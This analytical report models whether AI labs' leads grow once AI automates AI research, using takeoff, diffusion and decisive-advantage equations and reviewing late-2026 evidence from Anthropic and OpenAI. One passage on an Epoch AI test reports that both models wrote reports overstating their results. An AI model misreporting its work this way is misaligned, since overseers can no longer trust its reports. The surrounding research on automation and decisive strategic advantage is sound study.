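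A proper comparison would need an outside evaluator to run the same private tests on each lab's best internal model, on the same day and with the same budget per task. The labs would also have to disclose when staff first used each model. AISI already tests some models before release, though only those that labs provide. METR has had data on unreleased Anthropic models, but according to dprkay it was not allowed to share most of it. The evaluator could wait six months before publishing, to protect commercial secrets, and the results would still show how long past leads had been.

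Labs could prove when they made a discovery without revealing it by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the document that describes it. Once the document is released, anyone can confirm that it existed when the hash was published. Anthropic did this in April for software flaws that hadn't yet been fixed. If both companies had published hashes when they found the cryptographic weaknesses, releasing the findings later would show which company was first. They would also need to disclose when each had started looking and which earlier models they had tried without success.

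## What happens to a lead once AI does most of the research?

Once AI does most AI research, the leader's capability advantage will probably grow, but the number of months it is ahead may not, and neither advantage has to last. In formal models of automated research, the leader can pull away or a follower can stay close behind. The outcome depends mainly on whether a better model speeds up its owner's research more than leaked knowledge and shared access speed up rivals' research.

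### Why turnover might end

The case for a runaway leader has four steps:

1. AI systems will do most of the work of AI research.
2. Better AI systems will do this work faster.
3. The leading lab will have the best AI systems.
4. The leading lab will therefore improve faster than its rivals and pull away.

The fourth step needs more than the first three, because followers will have automated research too and some of what the leader discovers will reach them. The leader pulls away only if its AI gives it a bigger boost than followers get from their own AI and the leader's discoveries combined.

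In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with the lag between the leading project and the next. If the takeoff lasts weeks and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else has begun, even if the rival would have gone through the takeoff just as fast. If the takeoff lasts decades, several projects go through it together. Bostrom thought a fast or medium takeoff was likely. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he expected progress to speed up after a "crossover" point, when much of the effort to improve AI comes from the AI itself.

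The top American labs trail one another by weeks and Chinese labs trail them by months, so Bostrom's comparison favours a single leader only if the takeoff is very short.

In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a slower takeoff could also leave one project dominant. He reasoned that if technology advanced 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of four months to three years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. He later found that his argument was mistaken about step 4. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has applied the idea to countries, arguing that a temporary American lead over China could become durable if AI helps to build better AI.

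### When does research speed itself up?

Steps 1 and 2 create a feedback loop, but it may be too weak to accelerate progress, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) defines q as the number of times the quality of AI software doubles when the total research effort ever put into it doubles. Software here means training methods, data and everything else apart from chips. Progress accelerates if q is greater than 1.

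The reason is that, on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as good amounts to twice as many AI researchers. If q is exactly 1, the next doubling takes twice as much effort and has twice as many researchers working on it, so it takes as long as the last one. In general, each doubling takes

2^(1/q − 1)

times as long as the one before. The next table applies this to ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, and assumes that the first takes six months.

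| q | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | About 510 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 29 percent shorter | 1.7 years |

Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.2 for q, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and a second review's range of 0.5 to 2. As the table shows, ranges this wide allow almost any outcome. The underlying measurements come from narrow fields, with values of 0.8 for computer chess, about 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for problem-solving programs. Forethought puts the chance that software alone could sustain an acceleration at about 50 percent, ignoring regulation and other human obstacles.

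That chance rises to 75 percent if AI also designs better chips, and to 90 percent if AI and robots also build the chip factories. But chip companies sell to many labs, so these wider loops would speed up the whole field more than they would favour the lab with the best model.

Forethought's condition assumes that AI has already replaced human researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive one that also applies while AI does only part of the work. With staff and chips again held fixed, progress sustains its own acceleration if

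return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so this term is about 1. The last term is about 6.5, because multiplying effective training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to a model's ECI score. For the product of the three terms to exceed 1, the middle term must be more than 1/6.5, so each extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

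Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per ECI point. They base this on a spring 2026 survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive, and on the 16 ECI points that Anthropic's public models had gained since February 2025. Meeting the condition would have required a nearly twelvefold productivity gain over those 16 points. They also think that fourfold is very likely an overestimate, which would put the loop even further below the threshold.

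The threshold is uncertain, though. One of the estimates they list has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent they infer from the survey. They also expect the gain per point to rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A METR note by two of the paper's authors describes the calibration as "very loose". The calibration is better evidence that nobody knows how close the threshold is than that AI research is safely below it.

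### Faster research for everyone

Both conditions describe how fast research goes, whether one lab does it or twenty, but not how a lab compares with its rivals. Research can speed up across the field while labs keep changing rank.

Acceleration can even depend on labs learning from one another. The condition adds up every route by which past discoveries speed up new ones. Suppose two equal labs each get 0.6 of that sum from their own discoveries and another 0.6 from their rival's. Both accelerate while they learn from each other, because the sum is 1.2. If both become secretive, the sum for each falls to 0.6 and they slow down. A leader that hid its discoveries here would lose the acceleration that was supposed to widen its lead.

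In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo corrects his earlier mistake of treating a lead in ideas as a lead in time. He uses a simple model in which each project makes progress in proportion to the number of ideas it can use, and can publish its own ideas or hoard them.

If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader's advantage in ideas grows, because it started with more and so finds more, but its advantage in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind.

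If most progress is public, the leader's lead in time shrinks as research speeds up. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas nobody else has, and a follower gains access to 100 new ideas a year, so the follower is one year behind. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 100 secret ideas give the leader a lead of only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas.

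The correction doesn't rule out a dominant leader. Kokotajlo still thought that one company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A constant lag can also become more dangerous when progress is fast, because the leader's and follower's models differ more. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even companies with small differences in technical skill could end up with large differences in power.

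### Gan's gap equation

Gan adds leaks to this picture. Let v be the leader's speed in index points a month, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Then

change in G per month = v − a − δ × G.

The gap G settles at

G = (v − a) / δ,

and the lag is G / v. This is the earlier equation with c = v − a and with r, the leader's extra speed per point of lead, set to zero.

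As an illustration, suppose the leader gains 1.25 points a month, close to the recent pace of the ECI, and the follower's own research produces 0.75. Suppose also that δ is 0.106, as in Gan's scenario. The two speeds are round numbers, not measurements, and Gan's δ rests on forecasters' judgments.

| Case | v | a | δ | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.106 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
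| Both labs five times as fast | 6.25 | 3.75 | 0.106 | 23.6 | 3.8 |
| Only the leader five times as fast | 6.25 | 0.75 | 0.106 | 51.9 | 8.3 |
| Diffusion half as strong | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.053 | 9.4 | 7.5 |
| Both labs five times as fast, diffusion half as strong | 6.25 | 3.75 | 0.053 | 47.2 | 7.5 |
| Both labs and diffusion five times as fast | 6.25 | 3.75 | 0.53 | 4.7 | 0.8 |

If automation speeds up both labs equally, the capability gap grows fivefold and the lag does not change. The lag roughly doubles if only the leader speeds up or if the leader halves the leaks. The last row is closest to Kokotajlo's corrected argument. If copying speeds up as much as research does, the gap stays the same and the lag falls to about three weeks. This could happen if the follower's AI can work out a rival's methods from a few hints.

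The lag can also be written as (1 − a/v) / δ, so it depends on the ratio of the two speeds, not on how fast either lab is. However fast the leader becomes, the lag cannot settle above 1/δ, which is 9.4 months with these inputs. If two labs do their own research at the same speed, the lag settles at zero. The largest American labs are much closer to equal speed than Gan's follower is, which at equal capability does its own research at only 13 percent of the leader's speed.

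The capability gap takes time to reach its new level, covering half the distance in 6.5 months. Suppose both labs become five times as fast on 1 January. The follower, which was 3.8 months behind, needs only about five weeks to reach the level the leader had on that date, so its lag falls to about 1.1 months. The lag then climbs back to 2.2 months by the end of June and 2.9 by the end of the year, while the capability gap grows from 4.7 points to 18.3. An observer who tracked only lags in the first months of automated research could conclude that followers were catching up, even though the leader was pulling away.

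Much depends on Gan's assumption that diffusion grows in proportion to the gap. A follower 50 points behind would gain more than 5 points a month from the leader, four times the leader's own speed at the starting point. Staff moves and hints may not be able to deliver that much. Suppose diffusion can never supply more than 2 points a month. When both labs are five times as fast, the follower gains at most 5.75 points a month and the leader gains 6.25. Once diffusion reaches its limit, the gap grows by half a point every month without levelling off.

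The table also leaves out the heart of the runaway argument, because the leader's speed in it doesn't depend on how good its AI is. In Gan's full scenario it does. With the same chips, a model at the top of his capability scale does research ten times as fast as one at the bottom. Each extra bit of capability therefore makes the leader faster, by

r = ln 10 × speed ≈ 2.3 × speed,

where speed is the fraction of the scale that the leader covers each month. A lead reinforces itself when r is larger than δ.

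At the start of the takeoff the leader covers 1.2 percent of the scale a month, so r is 0.03, far below the 0.106 for diffusion. The two are equal when the leader covers 4.6 percent a month. With Gan's inputs, that happens about 12 months into an 18-month takeoff, when the leader is less than 30 percent of the way up. By the end, r is 0.8. Diffusion is therefore the stronger force for most of this scenario, and then the lead reinforces itself more strongly every month. The 12-month timing depends on the assumed tenfold speed-up and the assumed δ, so it is not a forecast. The scenario does show that a lead can start to reinforce itself after a year in which followers kept up.

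Even then, a follower with the same staff and chips as the leader would not fall more months behind. When it reached a given capability level, it would have AI as good as the leader had at that level, more chips than the leader had then, and whatever had leaked since. Its lag in months would shrink even as the gap in capability grew. For the lag to grow, the leader would also need an advantage that followers can't reproduce by reaching the same level later, such as a growing share of the world's chips.

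### Can a follower use the leader's model?

Step 3 assumes that the leader keeps the benefit of its best model to itself. The economist Parker Whitfill has questioned this with an example. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, uses GPT-7 to build GPT-8, and then sells access to GPT-8. A rival can use GPT-8 for its own research and build something like GPT-9 without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Because the rival uses the leader's model to do research instead of imitating it, the rival could overtake the leader.

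The leader would respond by keeping GPT-8 for its own staff. It could sell a weaker model, a narrow one, or only the things GPT-8 makes. It could also limit how much work each customer can order, which would be an effective barrier if automated research needs a lot of computation. The Mythos case suggests that a delay of about three months is realistic.

The same delay gives the leader a larger advantage when progress is faster. If the leader holds back a model for three months, that model is 3.75 points better than anything rivals can buy from the leader when progress is 1.25 points a month, and almost 19 points better when it is 6.25 points a month. If every point made research 9 percent more productive, the leader's productivity advantage would grow from 38 percent to about fivefold. That is an upper estimate, partly because the 9 percent is probably too high. A rival with a strong internal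 model would also have little need for the leader's, so withholding hurts distant followers more than close ones.

A project that keeps its innovations secret instead of selling them earns less and may then lose to projects that sell theirs, which is the first item in Kokotajlo's list of forces that might shorten a lead. Thieves could also steal the withheld model's parameters and immediately have the leader's best researcher. Whitfill's example therefore adds a condition to the runaway argument rather than refuting it. The leader must be able to afford to keep its best model to itself, and must be able to keep it secure.

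### Chips and other limits

AI researchers can think of experiments much faster than a lab can run them. If chips are the bottleneck, a better model adds little to the speed of research, and step 2 fails.

How much automated research adds to a lead depends on whether thinking can replace computing. Suppose a lab gets ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips for experiments. If progress comes only from experiments and each one needs a fixed amount of computation, the lab gains nothing. If careful thought can partly replace experiments and the two matter equally, research becomes about three times as fast. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. If the elasticity is below 1, a shortage of chips eventually stops the acceleration, however good the AI becomes.

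In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this number by fitting two versions of their model to data on the staff and computing resources of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive. Past data may be a poor guide anyway, because no lab in those years had far more research labour than its chips could support.

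Training is a second bottleneck, because some better algorithms pay off only in large training runs. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider,

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Automated research that raises A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because the lab lacks the chips to use the better algorithms. If the lab then doubles its chips, capability rises to 400. They point out that labs may have developed such algorithms precisely because they expected more chips, in which case research under a fixed supply would look for other kinds.

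These limits would slow every lab and change who benefits from automation. Where chips are scarce, the lab with the most chips improves fastest, whether or not it has the best model, so a runaway lead would depend on buying power. Better models would still help if they brought in the revenue to pay for chips, but that loop takes longer than one that runs entirely inside a lab's computers.

Improvements can also get lost between one generation of models and the next. People disagree about whether a loop with such losses counts as recursive self-improvement. According to METR, some writers use the term whenever AI helps make better AI, while Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

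Some losses arise because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the computation, and AI makes the second stage 100 times as efficient but can't improve the first. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes slightly less than twice as efficient, and further work on the second stage would save almost nothing. Other improvements have fixed limits. For example, a program that runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double its speed on that chip. AI may also become much better at tasks that a computer can check, including parts of its own training, but improve less at judging which research directions are promising.

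Cunningham and colleagues expect such unevenness to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows. A spurt would favor turnover, because the leader would jump ahead by using up the easy improvements, then slow down while followers made the same improvements. With Gan's δ, any part of the gap above its usual level would halve every 6.5 months. METR considers none of the evidence for these limits overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

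### Temporary and entrenched advantages

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) distinguishes two things people often mean by a lead. A first-mover advantage is a head start that fades once its cause is gone. A decisive economic advantage grows through feedback until the follower can no longer restore the balance. By these definitions, the leads of GPT-4 and o1 were first-mover advantages, since rivals erased both.

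Sytsma models two economies with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any work people can. Let x be the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI and z its advantage in how widely it uses AI. Once the head start is over, and as long as neither side is short of chips or capital,

change in x per year = λx × x + β × z

change in z per year = ρ × x + λz × z.

On its own, each gap shrinks if its λ term is negative and grows if it is positive. β measures how much an economy learns from using AI, and ρ measures how much improvements in AI increase its use. In this model, λx corresponds to r − δ, the balance between reinforcement and diffusion.

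If λx is positive, the advantage becomes entrenched. It can also do so when both gaps fade on their own, provided that

β × ρ > λx × λz.

In one of Sytsma's examples, both λ values are −0.2, so each gap would shrink by about a fifth a year on its own, while β and ρ are both 0.9. The left side is then 0.81 and the right side 0.04. Wide use improves the AI, which widens its use further, and the two gaps, which Sytsma measures as logarithms, roughly double every year until chips run short. In another example, both λ values are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The left side is then 0.005 and the right side about 0.06, so the head start disappears.

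A third route goes through hardware. When chips limit how widely an economy can use AI, the leader can spend its higher income on more chips, use more AI, learn more from it and earn more again. The shortage of chips slows the leader at first but later protects its lead, because the poorer follower can't afford as many. For companies, the equivalent is the loop from revenue to compute.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The advantage faded in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96 percent of those cases had a positive λx, meaning that AI quality reinforced itself. These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma assumed for λx, the value in dispute. Sytsma let λx vary evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in more than three fifths of the simulations. The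 upper limit of 0.50 assumes, among other things, that a quarter of the speed-up from automated research stays with the leader after leaks and imitation. If a tenth stayed, the limit would be about 0.2.

Sytsma and Gan also make very different assumptions about diffusion. At the fastest rate Sytsma allows, half of a gap in AI quality disappears in 2.3 years. With Gan's δ, half disappears in 6.5 months. Sytsma based his rate on how quickly ordinary research loses its value. The lags measured since 2023 fit Gan's rate better, at least for AI models. Whole economies may well adjust more slowly than labs.

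The length of the head start made no clear difference to whether an advantage became entrenched, because in the equations only the strengths of the feedbacks determine whether gaps grow. About 20 percent of advantages faded whether the head start lasted three months or two years. A longer head start did make the result more extreme. With quick investment, the share of simulations that reached a hundredfold income gap rose from 46 percent after a three-month head start to 62 percent after a two-year one.

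Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still escape after the leader's income reached five times its own. The follower's strongest response was to restrict the leader's access to chips and infrastructure and slow the leader's research. This prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases where the advantage came from wide use or hardware, but in only 12 percent of those where AI quality reinforced itself. Acting earlier raised the second figure to about 25 percent. In this model, a follower that waits for proof that automated research has made a lead permanent would usually act too late.

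## Has automation begun to change the pattern?

Automation has not visibly changed the pattern so far. AI does a growing part of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic's models have lately improved about twice as fast as before. But at the start of December 2026, the two companies' best public models have about the same ECI score. This is only slight evidence that turnover will continue after automation instead of leads reinforcing themselves, because no lab has reported that AI leads most of its research, and models built with substantial help from AI have only just begun to appear.

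### Weighing the three hypotheses

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change one's confidence in competing hypotheses. Each hypothesis H starts with a probability. Multiply it by the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if H is true, and then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

new probability of H = (old probability of H × likelihood under H) / sum of these products over all hypotheses.

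The lead changed hands often in the years before AI did much research. We would expect this if turnover is lasting or if leads reinforce themselves only after automation, so both hypotheses get a likelihood of 0.8 in this example. If leads had reinforced themselves throughout, we would expect one lab to have pulled away, so that hypothesis gets 0.1. These likelihoods and the equal starting probabilities are illustrative judgments.

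| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Likelihood of early turnover | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting turnover | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Reinforcement throughout | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Reinforcement after automation | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.47 |

The probability of reinforcement throughout falls from one in three to one in 17. The other two hypotheses become more likely but remain equally likely. That would be true even if the labs had changed places a hundred times before automation, since each change is as likely under one hypothesis as under the other.

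The likelihood of 0.1 applies only if reinforcement throughout means that a single lab pulls away. If a small group pulls away instead, its members can still overtake one another, so frequent turnover might have a likelihood of 0.6. The new probabilities are then 0.36, 0.27 and 0.36, and the record hardly counts against reinforcement throughout.

Distinguishing lasting turnover from reinforcement after automation requires a second period, in which AI does much of the research. The next table adds such a period, starting from probabilities of 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. Under reinforcement after automation, continued turnover has a likelihood of only 0.2 if AI does most of the research. If AI does about a quarter, the likelihood is 0.7, because the hypothesis predicts little change yet. The likelihoods under the other two hypotheses remain 0.8 and 0.1.

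| AI's share of research | What happens | Lasting turnover | Reinforcement throughout | Reinforcement after automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most | Turnover continues | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Most | One lab pulls away | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| About a quarter | Turnover continues | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| About a quarter | One lab pulls away | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.49 |

If AI does most of the research, continued turnover favours the hypothesis that turnover will last by 4 to 1, but the ratio is only 8 to 7 if AI does a quarter of it. It would take more than ten independent periods of turnover at the lower level of automation to provide as much evidence as one at the higher level. The strength of the evidence from late 2026 therefore depends on how much of the research has been automated.

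### How much of the research does AI do?

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. In February the share had been below 1 percent. Anthropic used ratings from its own models to produce the estimate. Other measures describe different parts of the work:

| Lab | Measure | Earlier | Later |
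|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of research and development that Claude leads | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August) |
| Anthropic | How often Claude's choice of next step held up against a researcher's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| OpenAI | Agent workdays per human workday | Under 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (mid-August) |
| OpenAI | Tasks of 2–4 hours that agents finish without help | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October) |
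| OpenAI | Tasks of 4–8 hours that agents finish without help | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October) |

The figures on next steps come from The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared what Claude would have done next with what the researcher did. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives the number of agent workdays. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the task results from OpenAI's follow-up in November.

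Measured by running time, AI did most of the research at OpenAI in August. Agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, or 76 percent of the total. But an agent can run for hours on something a person would have dropped after ten minutes, and high-level planning made up only a minimal part of the agents' output. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. If those decisions are the measure, AI did not do most of the research at either company.

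The share of work that Claude leads, 26 percent, is a useful sign of who is in charge, but it is also a poor measure of how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and gave no help with the rest, the remaining 74 percent would take as long as before, and research would go at most 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up must come from Claude's help with work that people lead.

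OpenAI's success rates have a different weakness, in that they cover only tasks that researchers chose to give an agent and whose outcome OpenAI could determine. The rate will rise if researchers learn which tasks suit agents and hand over more of them, even if the agents don't improve, and it will fall if researchers become more ambitious. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the results for its September report. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

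The rates also vary by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. People remain necessary long after agents can do half of the individual tasks, because a project needs many steps to go right. If a project consisted of ten tasks of two to four hours, and an agent had an independent 46 percent chance of completing each, the agent would finish all ten without help about once in 2,400 attempts.

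Even so, use is growing extremely fast. In mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at customer prices. When *Research acceleration* (2026) came out in November, the figure was $2,400. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028.

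Claude wrote about 80 percent of Anthropic's code by mid-2026, according to The Next Web, but more code does not necessarily mean more research. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to infer the increase in research from the increase in code. In his model, if researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and each result requires a fixed amount of both, even instant coding can at most double their code output. Anthropic has reported much larger increases, so either researchers can substitute coding for some of the other work, or much of the additional code contributes little. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his model, and a reader replied that faster coding had let them test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

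### What models could not do in October

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, tested a task more central to research. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still did not fully solve the task.

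*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar weakness in two case studies with unpublished research questions. Agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who posed the questions rejected both results. The article points out that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with verifiable answers, and that good results on these tests have encouraged talk of imminent self-improvement.

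These results are compatible with OpenAI's, since an agent can finish half of the short tasks on a researcher's list without being able to write a good list. They also don't rule out a large speed-up, because a researcher with ten ideas and a fast assistant will learn sooner which one works. But they matter for which hypothesis is right. As long as people supply the ideas, they can still take them to rivals, and a better model gives its owner less of an advantage than it would if it also chose what to try.

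Epoch AI tested models from June and July, and such evidence goes out of date quickly. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were quickly gaining the skills AI research needs, and that those skills were becoming harder to test.

### Has Anthropic sped up?

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was accelerating the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, chips, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic has probably been improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

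*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration in the next year.

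Epoch AI's public scores are roughly consistent with this. Anthropic's score rose from 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus in early March 2024 to 150.0 with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or 13 to 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 a year later. Even after subtracting two or three points for the upward drift in everyone's scores, the gain in that last year was at least 1.6 times the earlier pace.

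The finding surprised some specialists. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also explains that including Anthropic's unreleased models makes it hard to argue that there was a single jump when Mythos arrived and no other change of pace. The public models alone are consistent with that reading.

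Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, its methods would still help rivals who learned of them, and part of its present advantage comes from secrecy.

### How much faster are the researchers?

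Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers much more than twofold. Capability grows through better methods and more training compute. If each supplies half of the growth and compute keeps growing as before, growth from methods must triple for total growth to double. If methods supply two thirds, growth from methods must rise 2.5-fold.

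Better methods in turn need both researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI caused, and gets a range of 4 to 9. She then raises her estimate to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 from the company's internal models.

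The two numbers agree well, but both are uncertain. Cotra's follows from an assumed formula. The other relies on staff reports, which are hard to calibrate. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to its own research on the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

Even taken literally, a twelvefold speed-up would not show that research has begun to sustain its own acceleration. Under Cunningham and colleagues' rough condition, that would require each ECI point to make researchers about 15 percent more productive. Claude Fable 5.2 is roughly 30 points above the Claude model of February 2025, so a twelvefold gain works out to between 8 and 9 percent per point, compounded, close to their estimate of 9 percent from the spring survey. On these figures, AI helps researchers far more than it did in the spring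 because the models are much better, but the gain from each additional point has not grown.

Cotra argues that the speed-up could compound, and that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

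### Automation, or a late arrival?

A doubling of pace at one lab can also come from catching up. The forum writer nostalgebraist argues this from public ECI scores in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not change then but doubled about a year later, in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to coding agents, and Anthropic's may simply have come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later.

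If so, the main evidence that automation has changed the race is another example of diffusion. The timing supports this, at least for the start of the acceleration. Scores began to rise faster around October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research in February 2026. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

nostalgebraist's explanation has a gap of its own. Anthropic released a reasoning model in February 2025, eight months before its scores began to climb faster, so one has to assume that it took most of that year to apply the method at full scale. The explanation also says little about why the pace has held up since. METR's claim is that AI now keeps it up, whatever started it, and the evidence for that claim is mostly in the part Anthropic removed.

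Alternative trend lines are compatible with both a late arrival of reinforcement learning and automation that feeds on itself. dprkay favours a jump from the larger Mythos models followed by a moderate acceleration, with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If reinforcement learning arrived late, the pace should rise once and then hold steady, as it did at OpenAI, whereas self-reinforcing automation should keep raising the pace as models improve.

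Comparing Anthropic with its own past also doesn't show whether it improved faster than its rivals, which is what matters for a lead. METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others'. Anthropic may also have really accelerated more than its rivals. This would be expected if automation makes leads reinforce themselves and Anthropic was the most automated lab. But Anthropic was also behind when the acceleration began, and labs that are behind would be expected to improve faster if turnover is continuing.

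Anthropic's best public score rose by about 24 points between late 2025 and November 2026, while OpenAI's rose by 18 or 19. Anthropic had started five to six points behind, so its faster pace only brought it level. OpenAI also improved faster than its usual 14 points a year, even after allowing for drift. If it had kept to its old pace, Anthropic would now be clearly ahead.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

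OpenAI's pretraining loss seems at first to be the most dramatic sign of automation. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources a lab puts into training, predict a slowdown instead.

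The factor of seven reflects slow progress in the earlier years as much as fast progress in recent months. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same pretraining loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026. Part of the recent fall in loss therefore brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached with a bigger model.

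gw proposes an explanation that needs no automation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem with a model code-named Spud, around March 2026, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition. By then OpenAI had far more chips than its last successful pretraining run had used, so it could make several large steps in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 are enough for this, since outside estimates put a lab's largest training runs at three to four months each.

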